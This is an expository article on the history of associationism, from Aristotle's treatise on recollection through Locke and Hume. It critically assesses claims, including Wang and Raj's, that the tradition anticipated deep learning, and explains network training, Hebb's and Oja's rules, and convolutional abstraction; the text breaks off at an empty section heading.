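# Associationism from Aristotle to connectionism, and the claim that it anticipated deep learning

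## What associationism is and what it is said to have anticipated

Associationism is a family of theories that explain learning and thought by links that experience forms between ideas, stimuli or nerve cells. On such a theory, someone who has often encountered salt and pepper together tends to think of pepper when they think of salt, because of that history and without any reasoning in between. The philosopher John Locke gave the idea its name, "the association of ideas", in 1700, and it dominated English-speaking theories of the mind until the middle of the twentieth century. Computer scientists and philosophers now also credit the tradition with anticipating artificial neural networks, the technology behind present-day AI.

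In its boldest form, the claim traces deep learning back to Aristotle. Haohan Wang and Bhiksha Raj (2017), in *On the Origin of Deep Learning*, put Aristotle first in their table of milestones and write that the ancient laws of association "still serve as the fundamental assumptions of machine learning methods". Machine learning programs improve by finding patterns in data, and deep learning is the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered networks. Other engineers have repeated the claim. The historical sketch in *Per-Pixel Feedback for improving Semantic Segmentation* (2017), a work on labelling every pixel of an image, credits "a recent paper" with the link to Aristotle and gives the same date as Wang and Raj, 300 BC, although Aristotle died in 322 BC.

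Other versions start later. In *About that Nobel Prize in Physics…* (2025), the philosopher Peter Ludlow discusses the Boltzmann machine, a kind of neural network from the 1980s that was part of the work for which Geoffrey Hinton shared the prize. Ludlow argues that these machines basically implement ideas known since the late nineteenth century, with roots in several hundred years of British empiricism, the philosophy that traces knowledge to the senses. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* (2021) takes the comparison back to Locke and David Hume and concludes, "Like associationism, deep learning is a particular take on empiricism." The broadest list of ancestors is in NYU Abu Dhabi's description of *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, a book by the philosopher Cameron Buckner. It says the breakthroughs of deep learning "realized some of the most ambitious ideas" of Aristotle,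 Ibn Sina, Locke, Hume, William James and Sophie de Grouchy about the faculties of the mind.

These are different claims, partly because "associationism" is the name of several theories. Wang and Raj's claim is about laws of learning, Ludlow's is about a particular machine, and the book description's is about a set of mental faculties.

### Four theories with one name

An association is a link by which having one idea, or activating one unit of a network, tends to bring on another because of past experience. Writers have also used the word for the visible sequence of thoughts and for the learning process that forms the link, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationism in the Philosophy of Mind*. The article compares the link to a footpath that becomes easier to follow each time it is used. Almost all associationists accepted contiguity, or closeness in time or space,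 as one ground for an association. They disagreed about which other relations produce a link and about nearly everything else, so the article treats associationism as a research programme with shared questions.

Mandelbaum and Millière (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, separate four theories that share the name.

As a theory of learning, associationism holds that when a creature experiences two things in the right relation, its representations of them become linked. Activating one representation then tends to activate the other directly, without any computation in between. Each associationist has to specify what the right relation is, whether contiguity or something else.

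According to associationism as a theory of mental structure, the mind stores what it has learned as bare pairs, such as salt/pepper, without any rule or statement about them. Associating two things is therefore different from predication, which is saying something of something. A person with the pair green/toucan will think of green when thinking of toucans, but may never have had the thought that toucans are green. In principle, the link should work equally well in both directions. In practice, toucan will usually bring green to mind faster than the reverse, because green has many other competing associates, such as grass, tea and moss. Having a reason to drop an association doesn't remove it. Someone offered $50,000 to stop associating salt with pepper would still associate them. On the traditional view, only further experience can undo the pair, such as many encounters with one without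 the other.

Associationism can also be a theory of thinking, of how one thought leads to the next. Mandelbaum and Millière give the example of a jump from "this coffee shop is cold" to "Russia should annex Idaho", which someone might make only because Idaho and cold go together in that person's mind. They contrast this associative transition with an inference that depends only on the form of the beliefs. For example, someone who believes that the match is off if it rains, and that it is raining, concludes that the match is off, and the same step would work for any subject matter.

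Finally, associationism can be a theory of what implements thought. It holds that thought is implemented by a network of nodes, either nerve cells or simulated ones, joined by links of differing strength. The best-known version is connectionism, which models the mind with networks of simple units whose connection strengths change with experience.

Mandelbaum and Millière call someone who holds all four theories a pure associationist, an idealised figure that perhaps nobody has ever fully matched. It is easy to hold one of the theories without the others. Suppose a father always makes dinner as soon as he gets home. From those repeated pairings, a child may form an associative pair and think of dinner whenever the father walks in, or may learn the proposition that if daddy is home then dinner will come soon. A network of linked nodes can also run a rule-following program, and many philosophers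 who take thought to be rule-following computation have no objection to the brain being an associative network that carries it out.

A neural network is plainly associative only in its implementation, which consists of nodes and links. It is a separate question whether it learns by association, whether it stores pairs or something more like propositions, and whether its steps from one state to the next resemble free association or inference. A claim that associationism anticipated neural networks has to address these questions, because a web of connections alone does not show that the associationists were right.

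### How a neural network works and how it learns

A neural network is a calculation arranged as a set of simple, connected units. Each unit has an activation, a number often between 0 and 1. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number, and one unit's contribution to the next is its activation multiplied by that weight. The receiving unit adds up these contributions and turns the sum into its own activation. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism*, the threshold is 0.65, so a sum of 0.7 switches the unit fully on and a sum of 0.2 leaves it off.

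Engineers arrange the units in layers. In another example from the same article, each input unit stands for a feature of an animal ("has hooves", "swims", "has fangs") and each output unit for a kind of animal ("horse", "pig", "dog"). If both layers have 100 units and every input unit connects to every output unit, the network already has 10,000 weights. A deep network has additional layers between the input and output layers. Its designers do not choose the weights by hand.

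The usual way to find good weights is gradient training. It starts from weights that are of no use for the task, and it needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs currently are. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The slope is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Suppose a network has one input with activation 1, one weight of 0.02, no threshold, and one output that should be 1. Its output is 0.02. If the loss is the square of the difference between the output and 1, it is 0.98 × 0.98, or about 0.96. The slope is −1.96, negative because raising the weight lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, the weight rises by 0.05 × 1.96, to 0.118, and the loss falls to about 0.78. After many such steps the output is close to 1. A real network adjusts all its weights at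 once, over a very large number of examples. It uses backpropagation to work out how much each weight in its many layers contributed to the error.

This procedure changes each weight in whatever way reduces the error, so a weight does not grow merely because the units at its two ends were active together. The procedure also needs a target to measure the error against.

The training target for a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, comes from ordinary text, so nobody has to annotate it. Developers split a huge body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train the network to predict each token from the ones before it. The network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text reads "salt and pepper" and the network, given "salt and", assigns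 "pepper" a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. At a probability of 0.9, it would be 0.11. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, calls the range of abilities that such simple training produces one of the more startling discoveries in deep learning. Developers then train the model further on question-and-answer examples prepared by people and on people's rankings of its replies, as Ludlow describes for ChatGPT.

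A language model trained on text in which "pepper" follows "salt and" tends to produce the same sequence, which makes it seem familiar to readers of the associationists. But its predictions depend on much more than the last word or two. In a transformer, the network design behind language models like ChatGPT, each position in a text can draw on any earlier position, so in an article about winter roads, "salt and" may well lead to "grit".

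### Influence, resemblance and vindication

The claim that an older author anticipated deep learning can mean that the author influenced it, that the author described something similar, or that its success proves the author right. People who make the claim often shift between these meanings.

A claim of influence requires a documented route by which the older idea reached the later author. Buckner (2023), in *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, gives two examples. Albert Einstein wrote in 1946 that reading Hume and the physicist Ernst Mach had "decisively furthered" the central point of special relativity. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who published a mathematical model of networks of neurons in 1943, idolised Gottfried Leibniz. But Leibniz was a rationalist who held that the mind works with an innate logical calculus, so the first network modellers had a documented hero in the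 camp opposed to associationism. Associationist psychology also has a documented route. In 1951 Marvin Minsky, later a leading figure in AI, built a learning machine with 40 artificial synapses. According to Mandelbaum and Millière, he did so in close consultation with the behaviourist B. F. Skinner.

Two ideas can resemble each other without one having influenced the other. In 1651 Thomas Hobbes explained how someone in a conversation about the English Civil War could suddenly ask what a Roman penny was worth. The war brought to mind the handing over of the king, which brought to mind the handing over of Christ, and then the thirty pence paid for his betrayal. For Hobbes, experiences that once followed each other in the senses go on following each other in thought. Ludlow compares this with the way a search engine completes a half-typed query from successions of words it has met before.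 The comparison is fair, but the engineers did not need Hobbes to think of the method. Resemblances are also easy to find when the description is loose enough. "Use strengthens the connection" is true of Hobbes's train of thoughts and many neural networks, but also of a footpath that becomes clearer as people walk on it.

On the strongest reading, the success of neural networks shows that associationism was right. Rothschild argues for a version of this, "a modest but genuine associationism" that applies to how systems learn and leaves open how they reason once trained. Buckner makes a related claim, that deep learning's achievements "vindicate a moderately empiricist approach to cognition". Empiricism is about where knowledge comes from, while associationism is about the mechanism that acquires it, and a person can accept either without the other.

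Any argument of this kind also needs the premise that networks learn in something like the way people do. Rothschild leaves the premise open and argues only about what would follow if it were true. Ludlow rejects it, observing that aeroplanes fly but nobody should study them to understand birds. He believes that the empiricists had the main idea behind Boltzmann machines long before Hinton, but that neither these machines nor their successors teach us anything about human language. He adds that present language models make no real use of Boltzmann machines, so even perfectly anticipating those machines would not mean anticipating language models. *The Future of Computational Linguistics* points out that big, fast, cheap computers now let people build and test versions of associationism, which the philosophers and the "rat-runners" could do only in a much more limited way.

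### Three questions for each claim

Three questions help to sort out a particular claim of anticipation.

1. **Does the old text say it?** The question sounds trivial, but engineers often know the text from somebody's summary of a summary, and "law" and "association" are sometimes the summariser's words.
2. **Did it reach the people who built the networks?** Citations, letters, teachers and reading lists count as evidence here. A similar-sounding sentence does not.
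3. **Does the mechanism match?** To answer this one has to compare what the links connect, what makes a link stronger or weaker, and what happens when something activates one end of it.

Only if the mechanism matches does vindication become worth discussing, and even then it depends on the premise about human learning.

The main authors, with the dates of the works that matter most to the claim, are these:

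- Aristotle, *On Memory and Recollection*, fourth century BC
- John Locke, *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, fourth edition, 1700
- David Hume, *A Treatise of Human Nature*, 1739
- David Hartley, *Observations on Man*, 1749
- Herbert Spencer, *The Principles of Psychology*, 1855
- Alexander Bain, *The Senses and the Intellect*, 1855, and *Mind and Body*, 1873
- William James, *The Principles of Psychology*, 1890
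- Edward Thorndike, 1898, and Ivan Pavlov, 1902, on learning in animals
- Donald Hebb, *The Organization of Behavior*, 1949
- Frank Rosenblatt, on the perceptron, 1958
- Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, on conditioning, 1972
- John Hopfield, on the network that bears his name, 1982
- David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, on backpropagation, 1986

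## Aristotle on recollection and the claim that his laws underlie machine learning

Wang and Raj make the most explicit version of the claim about Aristotle. In their table of milestones they credit him with having "introduced Associationism, started the history of human's attempt to understand brain". The next entry is the Scottish psychologist Alexander Bain in 1873, more than two thousand years later. In the text that follows they quote a paragraph by Aristotle on how people recollect things, and they attribute four laws of association to him:

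- **Contiguity:** things or events close together in space or time tend to become associated in the mind.
- **Frequency:** the strength of the association between two events is proportional to how often they occur.
- **Similarity:** the thought of one event tends to trigger the thought of a similar event.
- **Contrast:** the thought of one event tends to trigger the thought of an opposite event.

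They then give three examples of how machine learning still assumes these laws. Clustering programs group samples that are near each other. Models put more emphasis on explanatory variables that often occur with the outcome. And similar items usually get similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent items inside a model, while dissimilar items get dissimilar ones.

Wang and Raj took the quoted paragraph and the four laws from different sources. The paragraph is the Scottish philosopher Sir William Hamilton's translation, and they cite William Burnham, who wrote a history of theories of memory in 1888, for the view that it was the starting point of associationism. For the laws they cite a 2000 text by C. George Boeree, now part of LibreTexts' *Foundations of Psychology*. Boeree gives the same four laws in the same order, with the same example of an apple.

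Wang and Raj misread Boeree's account of Aristotle. Boeree writes that for Aristotle association took place in the "common sense", where the look, smell and taste of an apple come together. This is a technical term for the central faculty of perception, which combines what the separate senses perceive. Wang and Raj take it in its everyday meaning and write that the feel or smell of an apple should lead to the concept of an apple "as common sense". They also describe Augustine of Hippo, who was born in AD 354, as a contemporary of Aristotle. Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the body and that the heart was the central organ of perception.

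### Remembering and recollecting

Aristotle's *On Memory and Recollection*, which J. I. Beare translated as *On Memory and Reminiscence*, has two short chapters and is difficult to interpret. Medda (2009), in *Aristotle's On Memory and Recollection*, points out that Aristotle's surviving works were probably mostly lecture notes, and that the Greek of this one is corrupt in several places.

In the first chapter, Aristotle says that to remember something is to have an image of it and take the image as a likeness of something past. He compares the image to a painting of a man called Koriskos, which a viewer can see as just a painted figure or as a portrait of him. Any animal that perceives time can remember in this sense.

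The second chapter is about recollection, which is recovering something one experienced or learned and has since lost. Aristotle writes that recollection is possible because "one movement has by nature another that succeeds it in regular order". Perception leaves these movements behind in the body. Sutton (2020), in *Movements, Memory, and Mixture*, explains that they travel in *pneuma*, a mixture of air and heat that the blood carries, and that Aristotle elsewhere likened them to little eddies in a river, which may keep their form or break up against an obstacle. One movement may follow another by necessity, and so always, or by custom, and so only in most cases.

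Someone trying to recollect therefore looks for a movement that the wanted one usually follows. In the famous passage that Wang and Raj quote, Aristotle says that people start from something present or from some other thought, and from something similar to what they seek, contrary to it, or next to it. He explains that these starting points work because their movements are in some cases identical with those of the thing sought, in others simultaneous with them, and in others a part of them, leaving only a small remainder to be aroused.

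His own example is a person who tries to think of autumn and gets there from milk, by way of white, mist and moist. He also describes a series of nine letters and recommends starting from the middle, because one can move in either direction from there. The details of that passage are obscure, but Aristotle clearly says in it that the same starting point can lead several ways, and that a person who misses the old path tends to take the more customary one. For a similar reason, someone searching for a name may say one that resembles it instead.

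Aristotle describes recollection as something that takes effort. A person who can reach the next item only with somebody else's help has forgotten it and has to learn it again. A person who succeeds "infers that he formerly saw, or heard" the thing, and Aristotle calls the process a mode of inference and a sort of investigation. He thinks only creatures that can deliberate can investigate like this, so as far as he knows only humans recollect, although many other animals remember. He adds that slow people tend to have good memories, while quick-witted people are better at recollecting.

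Modern commentators disagree about how the two chapters fit together. Julia Annas held that Aristotle was discussing two kinds of memory. Bloch, who published a new edition of the Greek text in 2007, argues that recollection is not a kind of memory. According to *Aristotle on Memory and Recollection* (2008), a review of that edition, Bloch takes Aristotle's concept of memory to be much narrower than ours, limited to having an image and viewing it as representing something past. Sakai (2023), in *Aristotle on Recollection in De Memoria et Reminiscentia*, agrees with Bloch that Aristotle had a separate theory of recollection, but thinks remembering and recollecting are more closely connected. For instance, someone who is unsure whether an image is a memory may settle the question by recollecting.

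Richard Sorabji, whose 1972 translation and commentary became the standard one in English, is the most favourable of them to the associationist reading. In his entry on *anamnesis*, the Greek word for recollection, he describes it as a deliberate search by association of ideas, and says it is too much like reasoning to belong to non-rational animals. So even on his reading, the associations serve a search that a person conducts.

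### Laws, frequency and thinking in general

Aristotle mentioned contiguity, similarity and contrast in half a sentence, as places to start when trying to recollect something, and did not call them laws. The phrase "natural law" does occur in Beare's translation, but in a remark that accidents happen even in nature and that custom is less regular than nature. Aristotle did believe that recollection has regularities, since he wrote that custom makes the movements tend to follow one another in a certain order. It is fair to say that he noticed the relations that later writers turned into laws. According to *Aristotle On Memory. Second edition* (2006), a review of the reissue of Sorabji's book, Sorabji writes only that people have hailed the treatise as the ancient formulation of the laws of association.

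Readers have also found different numbers of laws in Aristotle. The poet and critic Samuel Taylor Coleridge found five, as described below. *David Hartley's psychobiological associationism and the legacy of Aristotle* (1997), an article on the history of neuroscience, gives three: similarity, contrast and contiguity. Boeree lists four early in his chapter but later writes that the principles of the Scottish philosopher Thomas Brown (resemblance, contrast, and nearness in space and time) were "just like Aristotle's", and that Brown then added frequency as one of several secondary laws. The Catholic encyclopedia on the website New Advent also puts frequency among the secondary laws, which determine how firm an association is.

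Aristotle discussed frequency, the law that matters most for a comparison with machine learning. He wrote that we quickly recollect what we often think about, and that "frequency tends to produce" the regularity of nature. But he had already noted that some movements form a stronger habit after one experience than others do after many, which is why we remember some things we saw only once better than things we saw often. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and Raj's version, in which the strength of an association is proportional to the number of occurrences. Wang and Raj added the word "proportional" to their source, Boeree, who had said only that the strength grows with frequency.

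Similarity, contrast and nearness are relations between the thing a person starts from and the thing the person wants to recall. Frequency, or custom, instead affects which way the mind goes once it has started.

Commentators since Themistius, in the fourth century AD, have commonly held that Aristotle applied association only to deliberate recollection. Hamilton argued that Aristotle meant it as a general theory that applied to every train of thought. The treatise gives some support to Hamilton. Aristotle says that people also recollect without trying, when one movement happens to bring on another. He describes people who resolve to stop humming a tune and then find themselves humming it again, and he compares the effort to recollect with throwing a stone, which the thrower cannot stop once it has left the hand.

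These remarks extend association to things that come back to us unbidden, but not to reasoning. An associationist about thinking tries to explain apparent inference by association, whereas Aristotle explained a use of association by its likeness to inference. He developed his theory of inference in other books, as a theory of which conclusions follow from which premises. Nothing in *On Memory and Recollection* implies that concepts or beliefs consist of associated parts. Of the four theories called associationism, his chapter contains part of the one about learning, because custom forms some of the sequences, and part of the one about how one thought leads to the next.

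Sorabji notes that Plato had described recollection as involving an association of ideas before Aristotle did. In the *Phaedo*, the sight of a lyre reminds a lover of the person who plays it. But Plato was interested in how we could be reminded of things the soul knew before birth, and unlike Aristotle, he did not describe a step-by-step search or explain recollection by movements in the body.

### How Aristotle became the founder

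Medieval scholars knew the treatise well, and Thomas Aquinas wrote a commentary on it in the thirteenth century. The blog post *recollection and association* (2005) reproduces his explanation of how we recollect something from what is near it, as when thinking of a father brings his son to mind. He says the same of nearness "of association, of place, or of time". Aristotle's theory was not the dominant one, however. According to Bloch, Latin scholars found the Arabic theories of memory fuller and easier to understand, and they already had Augustine's.

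In 1748 David Hume wrote that he could not find any philosopher who had tried to enumerate the principles of association, and he offered his own list of three, which the next section discusses. Wang and Raj, however, write that Hume reduced Aristotle's four laws to three.

In *Biographia Literaria* (1817), Coleridge named Aristotle as the discoverer of the law of association. The fifth chapter is a reply to Sir James Mackintosh, who had told a London audience that Thomas Hobbes discovered the law and that David Hartley, the physician who built a psychology on it, stood to Hobbes as Newton stood to Kepler. Coleridge answered that René Descartes had published the idea before Hobbes, that the Spanish humanist Juan Luis Vives had stated it before either of them, and that Aristotle had stated it first and most fully. He credited Aristotle with a general law, that ideas which have been together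 acquire a power of recalling each other, and with five "occasioning causes" under it, which do not include frequency: connection in time, nearness in space, cause and effect, likeness, and contrast.

The chapter also accuses Hume of borrowing from Aquinas. Coleridge noticed how closely Aquinas's commentary resembled Hume's essay on association. His friends agreed that the resemblance was too close for coincidence but doubted that Hume would have opened Aquinas. Coleridge writes that a Mr Payne then showed Mackintosh some volumes of Aquinas that had belonged to Hume and had marks in his handwriting, and that these included the commentary on this treatise. If true, this would document a route from Aristotle to Hume. But Coleridge is only reporting what one man showed another, and marks in the margin would not prove that Hume took his principles from the commentary.

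Coleridge made Aristotle the founder because he wanted an authority who had described the facts of association without explaining them, as Hartley did, by vibrations in the nerves. In the title of his next chapter, he claimed that Hartley's theory was untenable and unsupported by the facts wherever it departed from Aristotle's. So he insisted that Aristotle carefully distinguished the "movements" of recollection from material motion. This conflicts with Aristotle's treatise, which describes recollection as a search for an image in a bodily substrate, and Sutton reads the movements as literal motions in the blood. Coleridge also called association the universal law of the "passive fancy and mechanical memory", which is almost the opposite of Aristotle's deliberate search, which only humans can carry out.

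Hamilton went further in the notes to his 1846 edition of the philosopher Thomas Reid's works. He called Aristotle the founder and finisher of the theory of association, and thought the world had taken two thousand years to become intelligent enough to understand him. Burnham admired Aristotle's treatise and called it the first scientific study of memory, but he suspected that Hamilton had read too much into it. He remarked that Hamilton's discussion could almost persuade a reader that Aristotle was the first Scottish philosopher. Wang and Raj cite Burnham for Aristotle's place at the start of associationism, but they do not mention his doubts about Hamilton's reading.

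Nineteenth-century readers who already had a theory of association went looking for its origin and named Aristotle as its founder. According to the 1997 article on Hartley, Hobbes, Locke and George Berkeley incorporated Aristotle's laws into their writings, so some of his observations may have reached the British associationists. Neither that article nor Wang and Raj's history connects his text to an engineer who used it in building a network.

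### Do the machine-learning examples match?

Even without influence, the mechanism could still match. Wang and Raj's first example is clustering. Clustering and contiguity both involve things that are "near", but in different senses. Suppose a program groups patients by height and weight, and the first patient is 170 cm and 70 kg, the second 171 cm and 71 kg, and the third 190 cm and 110 kg. By the usual formula, the distance between the first two is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, and the distance between the first and third is √(20² + 40²), or about 45. The program will therefore group the first two together, even if they visited the clinic ten years apart while the first and third sat side by side in the waiting room. A person in that waiting room would associate the first with the third. The program measures likeness in height and weight, so the example illustrates similarity, if it illustrates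 any of the four laws.

The example for frequency is the claim that models attend to variables that often occur with the outcome. Suppose 50 of 100 patients are ill. All 100 drank water that day, and 20 of the ill patients, but none of the healthy ones, have a rash. Drinking water occurred with illness 50 times and the rash only 20 times, but a model that predicts illness will learn nothing from the water, because the healthy patients drank it too. It will learn a good deal from the rash, because the probability of illness in this group is 100% with a rash and 37.5% (30 out of 80) without one. A variable matters to the extent that it improves the prediction, and a rare variable can improve it more than a common one.

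There are learning rules that do depend on two things occurring together, and Wang and Raj describe the best known of them a page or two later. Hebb's rule strengthens the connection between two units when they are active together. In their notation,

change in weight = learning rate × input × output

They call its drawbacks obvious, because the weight keeps growing with every co-occurrence. Suppose that a unit has one input, always 1, and that its output is the input multiplied by the weight. With a starting weight of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the weight grows by a tenth at each step and reaches about 59 after fifty steps. A larger weight produces a larger output, which produces a larger increase. The Finnish computer scientist Erkki Oja dealt with this in 1982 by adding a term that holds the weight down:

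change in weight = learning rate × output × (input − output × weight)

In the same example, the weight now rises towards 1 and stays there, because the bracket is zero when the weight is 1. So by Wang and Raj's own account, a working network cannot rely on the law of frequency in the simple form they attribute to Aristotle.

Embeddings are their best example, at least for similarity. Items with similar embeddings are represented by similar numbers, so whatever a network has learned to do with one partly carries over to the other. Aristotle also relied on overlap to explain why a similar thing is a good starting point for recollection, since its movements are partly those of the thing sought. But he took it for granted that some things are alike, whereas a network has to learn which items to treat as alike. "Tea" and "coffee" end up with similar embeddings because they occur in similar sentences.

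The comparison fails for the law of contrast. According to that law, the thought of hot tends to bring on the thought of cold, so opposites should be close together in the mind. Wang and Raj's example puts dissimilar items far apart, so a program that retrieved the nearest neighbours of "hot" would never find "cold". Trained word embeddings often do place opposites near each other, because "hot" and "cold" appear in similar sentences, such as those about soup. This is closer to the law of contrast but the opposite of what Wang and Raj describe, and the network learns it from those sentences, without a special rule for opposites.

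The passage about the letters, which Wang and Raj leave out, resembles present-day networks more than the one they quote does. In it, one item can lead to any of several others, and past custom makes one of them more likely to come next. A language model similarly assigns a probability to every possible next word. But the person in Aristotle's account is looking for something in particular. If the customary path leads to the wrong letter, the person notices, starts again from another place, and on finding the right one infers that they have met it before.

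## Locke, Hume and the philosophical reading of deep networks

Aristotle described how one thought leads to another when a person tries to recall something. John Locke used association to explain why sensible people believe absurd things. He noticed that fair-minded people will keep defending an opinion after being shown the evidence against it, and he did not think vanity or a bad education fully explained this. In *Of the Association of Ideas*, a chapter he added to the fourth edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, he called this unreasonableness a degree of madness and wrote that actual madness springs from the same root.

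### Locke on association and error

Locke writes that some ideas have a natural connection, which it is reason's job to trace. Others are unrelated and become joined in someone's mind only through chance or custom, after which one cannot appear without the other. He calls these accidental connections associations. A foolish maid tells a child about goblins in the dark, and the child may never again be able to think of darkness without them. Someone who once ate too much honey feels sick at the mention of it. A young man who learned to dance in a room with an old trunk could afterwards dance well only if that trunk, or one like it, was in its place.

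Locke thought the same thing happened to whole religious and philosophical sects. Education and "the constant din of their party" join certain ideas so firmly that members sincerely cannot separate them. Someone who has always joined the idea of infallibility to a particular person will believe, on that person's word, that one body can be in two places at once. Locke called this the foundation of the greatest errors in the world, and of almost all errors.

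Locke tentatively explains association by suggesting that thoughts may be motions in the "animal spirits", the fine fluid then believed to run through the nerves, and that motions that often take the same route wear it into a smooth path. This would explain why a musician's fingers can play a familiar tune while the musician thinks about something else. Repetition is not always necessary, since one strong impression can make an association that lasts for life. Argument cannot break such an association, so a mother who has lost a child gets no relief from reasonable consolations until time and disuse have loosened the connection.

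The worn path resembles a weight that grows with use, but the rest of the picture fits modern networks less well. A network's weight stays the same until further training changes it, rather than fading through disuse. Locke was also describing a fault in thinking, so the closest parallel in machine learning is a fault too. A program that has learned to recognise cows from photographs in which they always stand on grass may miss a cow on a beach, much as the dancer could not dance well without his trunk.

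The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports doubt about whether Locke was an associationist at all. He thought the mind builds complex ideas, such as that of an army, out of simple ones, and many later associationists counted this as association. But Locke thought the mind is active when it builds complex ideas and passive when associations form.

### Hume on association and expectation

David Hume used association to explain ordinary thought. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) he divided the contents of the mind into impressions, such as the sight of a red apple, and ideas, which are fainter. Every simple idea copies an earlier impression. One idea tends to introduce another according to three principles, which Hume illustrated in 1748. A portrait makes us think of the sitter (resemblance), the mention of one room in a building makes us think of the others (contiguity), and the thought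 of a wound makes us think of the pain that follows it (cause and effect). He considered contrast as a fourth principle but rejected it as a mixture of causation and resemblance.

Cause and effect was the most important kind of association in Hume's philosophy. We cannot tell from the look of a flame that it will be hot. After feeling heat from many flames, we expect it when we see another, and Hume thought that our idea of a causal power comes from this expectation. He argued that all our reasoning about matters of fact rests on the same habit. He thus used the mechanism that Locke had blamed for phobias and sects to explain how people can find their way about the world. Immanuel Kant later objected that ideas which merely follow one another do not yet make a judgement. Hume himself wrote that the causes of association were mostly unknown.

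Hume also held that the strength of an expectation follows the proportion of past cases. If nineteen ships out of every twenty have come back from a voyage, we expect a ship to return with a corresponding degree of confidence. This has a close counterpart in the training of language models. Suppose that a phrase occurs twenty times in the training text, that "home" follows it nineteen times, and that "away" follows it once. If the model gives "home" the probability *p* and "away" the rest, its average loss on these cases is

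−(0.95 × ln *p* + 0.05 × ln(1 − *p*))

The loss is 0.29 when *p* is 0.8, 0.24 when *p* is 0.99, and lowest, at 0.20, when *p* is 0.95. Training therefore pushes the model towards the proportion Hume would have predicted, but by reducing an error rather than by counting.

The parallel is exact only for phrases that occur often. Most long phrases occur once or never in the training text, so a model has to apply what it learned from similar ones. Hume's account also needs similarity, because no two flames are quite the same, but he assumed that the mind can tell which things resemble each other. How the mind does this became the main subject of the philosophical comparison with deep networks.

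### The general idea of a triangle

Every triangle anyone has seen had sides of some definite length, yet people can think about triangles in general and prove things about all of them. Locke explained this by abstraction, in which the mind leaves out what differs between triangles and keeps what they have in common. In the fourth book of the *Essay*, he remarked that forming the general idea takes some pains and skill, because it must not be equilateral, scalene, or any other particular sort, but "all and none of these at once".

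George Berkeley quoted the passage and mocked it in the introduction to his *Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710, online in the Corpus of Electronic Texts). If general words required such ideas, he wrote, two children could not chat about their sugar-plums and rattles until they had tacked together countless inconsistencies. He thought nobody has such an idea, and that we instead think of one particular triangle and let it stand for the rest.

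In "Of abstract ideas", a section of the *Treatise*, Hume called Berkeley's view that general ideas are particular ideas attached to a general term one of the most valuable recent discoveries in the learned world. He added arguments of his own, including that nobody can have an idea of a line without a definite length, because ideas are copies of impressions and nobody has ever had an impression of such a line.

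He then used association to explain how a particular idea can represent a whole class of things. When we find a resemblance among several things, we give them all the same name. Hearing the name later brings one of them to mind, with its particular size and proportions, and makes us ready to think of the others if we need them. Suppose we hear "triangle", picture an equilateral one and conclude that the three angles of a triangle are always equal. The other sorts of triangle "immediately crowd in upon us", and we see that the conclusion is false.

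Hume noticed that people can sometimes reason almost entirely with words. They talk about government, church, negotiation and conquest without spelling out everything these words cover. Yet if someone said that in war the weaker side always resorts to conquest, when they should have said negotiation, we would notice the mistake at once, because we are in the habit of relating these words in certain ways. Of all Hume's remarks, this may come closest to describing a language model trained on text alone, which also learns how words go together. But Hume's speakers got their ideas from experience before they formed habits of using the words.

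Hume thought the right examples come to mind at the right moment because of "a kind of magical faculty in the soul", which he said is strongest in geniuses and which nobody can explain.

In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner draws two problems from this quarrel. Locke has to explain how a mind that meets only particular triangles, with incompatible features, can form one representation that covers them all. Berkeley and Hume have to explain how the mind finds suitable examples to stand for the whole class. Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks, the kind behind most of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s, solve both problems.

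### How the network does it

A convolutional network alternates two operations. In the first, the network applies a small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the image. Take a filter that subtracts the brightness of each pixel from that of its right-hand neighbour, and apply it to two rows of seven pixels, in which 0 is dark and 1 is light:

- 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 becomes 0 0 1 0 0 0
- 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 becomes 0 1 0 0 0 0

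The 1 marks where dark turns to light. (Where light turns to dark the result is −1, which the network replaces with 0.) The other operation, max-pooling, keeps only the largest value in each neighbourhood. With neighbourhoods of three, both rows become 1 0, which means an edge lies somewhere on the left. The two images differed at every earlier step but are now the same. A row whose edge lies further to the right, 0 0 0 0 0 1 1, becomes 0 1.

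The next layer applies new filters to these simplified results. It can, for instance, respond to a corner as a combination of lines, without depending on the exact position of each line. Pooling over several filters that respond to edges at different angles also gives some tolerance of tilt. Later layers build shapes out of corners and objects out of shapes. Engineers choose this general arrangement, but training sets the weights, so nobody specifies what a line or a corner is.

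Buckner calls the whole process transformational abstraction. Differences in size, position and angle make recognition hard. Compared point by point, a picture of a cat from the front looks more like a picture of a dog from the front than one of the same cat from behind. Each pair of layers redescribes the image in a way that depends less on these differences. Buckner borrows an image from the neuroscientists James DiCarlo, Davide Zoccolan and Nicole Rust, who likened the categories to sheets of paper crumpled together into a ball, which the brain has to unfold until it can separate them. By the end of the process, triangles of every shape lie together in one region, away from the squares.

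Buckner thinks that region is what Locke needed. It is "all" triangles because it covers every sort, and "none" of them because it does not depict any particular triangle. He suggests that Locke was struggling to express a theory for which the philosophy and mathematics of his day had no vocabulary.

The same transformations can help with Hume's problem if a network runs them in reverse, starting from a point in the region and ending with a particular image. In 2015 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a network that generated pictures of chairs from many angles, including new chairs halfway between two existing ones. Reversal takes extra work because pooling discards information. In the example above, both rows of pixels produce the values 1 0, so a network running in reverse has to fill in the edge's position based on what is likely, or use additional layers trained to supply it.

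Buckner also uses chairs to answer an old complaint about AI. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote that no program could find arbitrary chairs in arbitrary images, because researchers did the abstracting themselves and left the program only the search. By 2018 the best networks labelled chairs with 50 to 70% accuracy in a standard collection of photographs, where chairs were the hardest of twenty categories.

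### Whose theory the network supports

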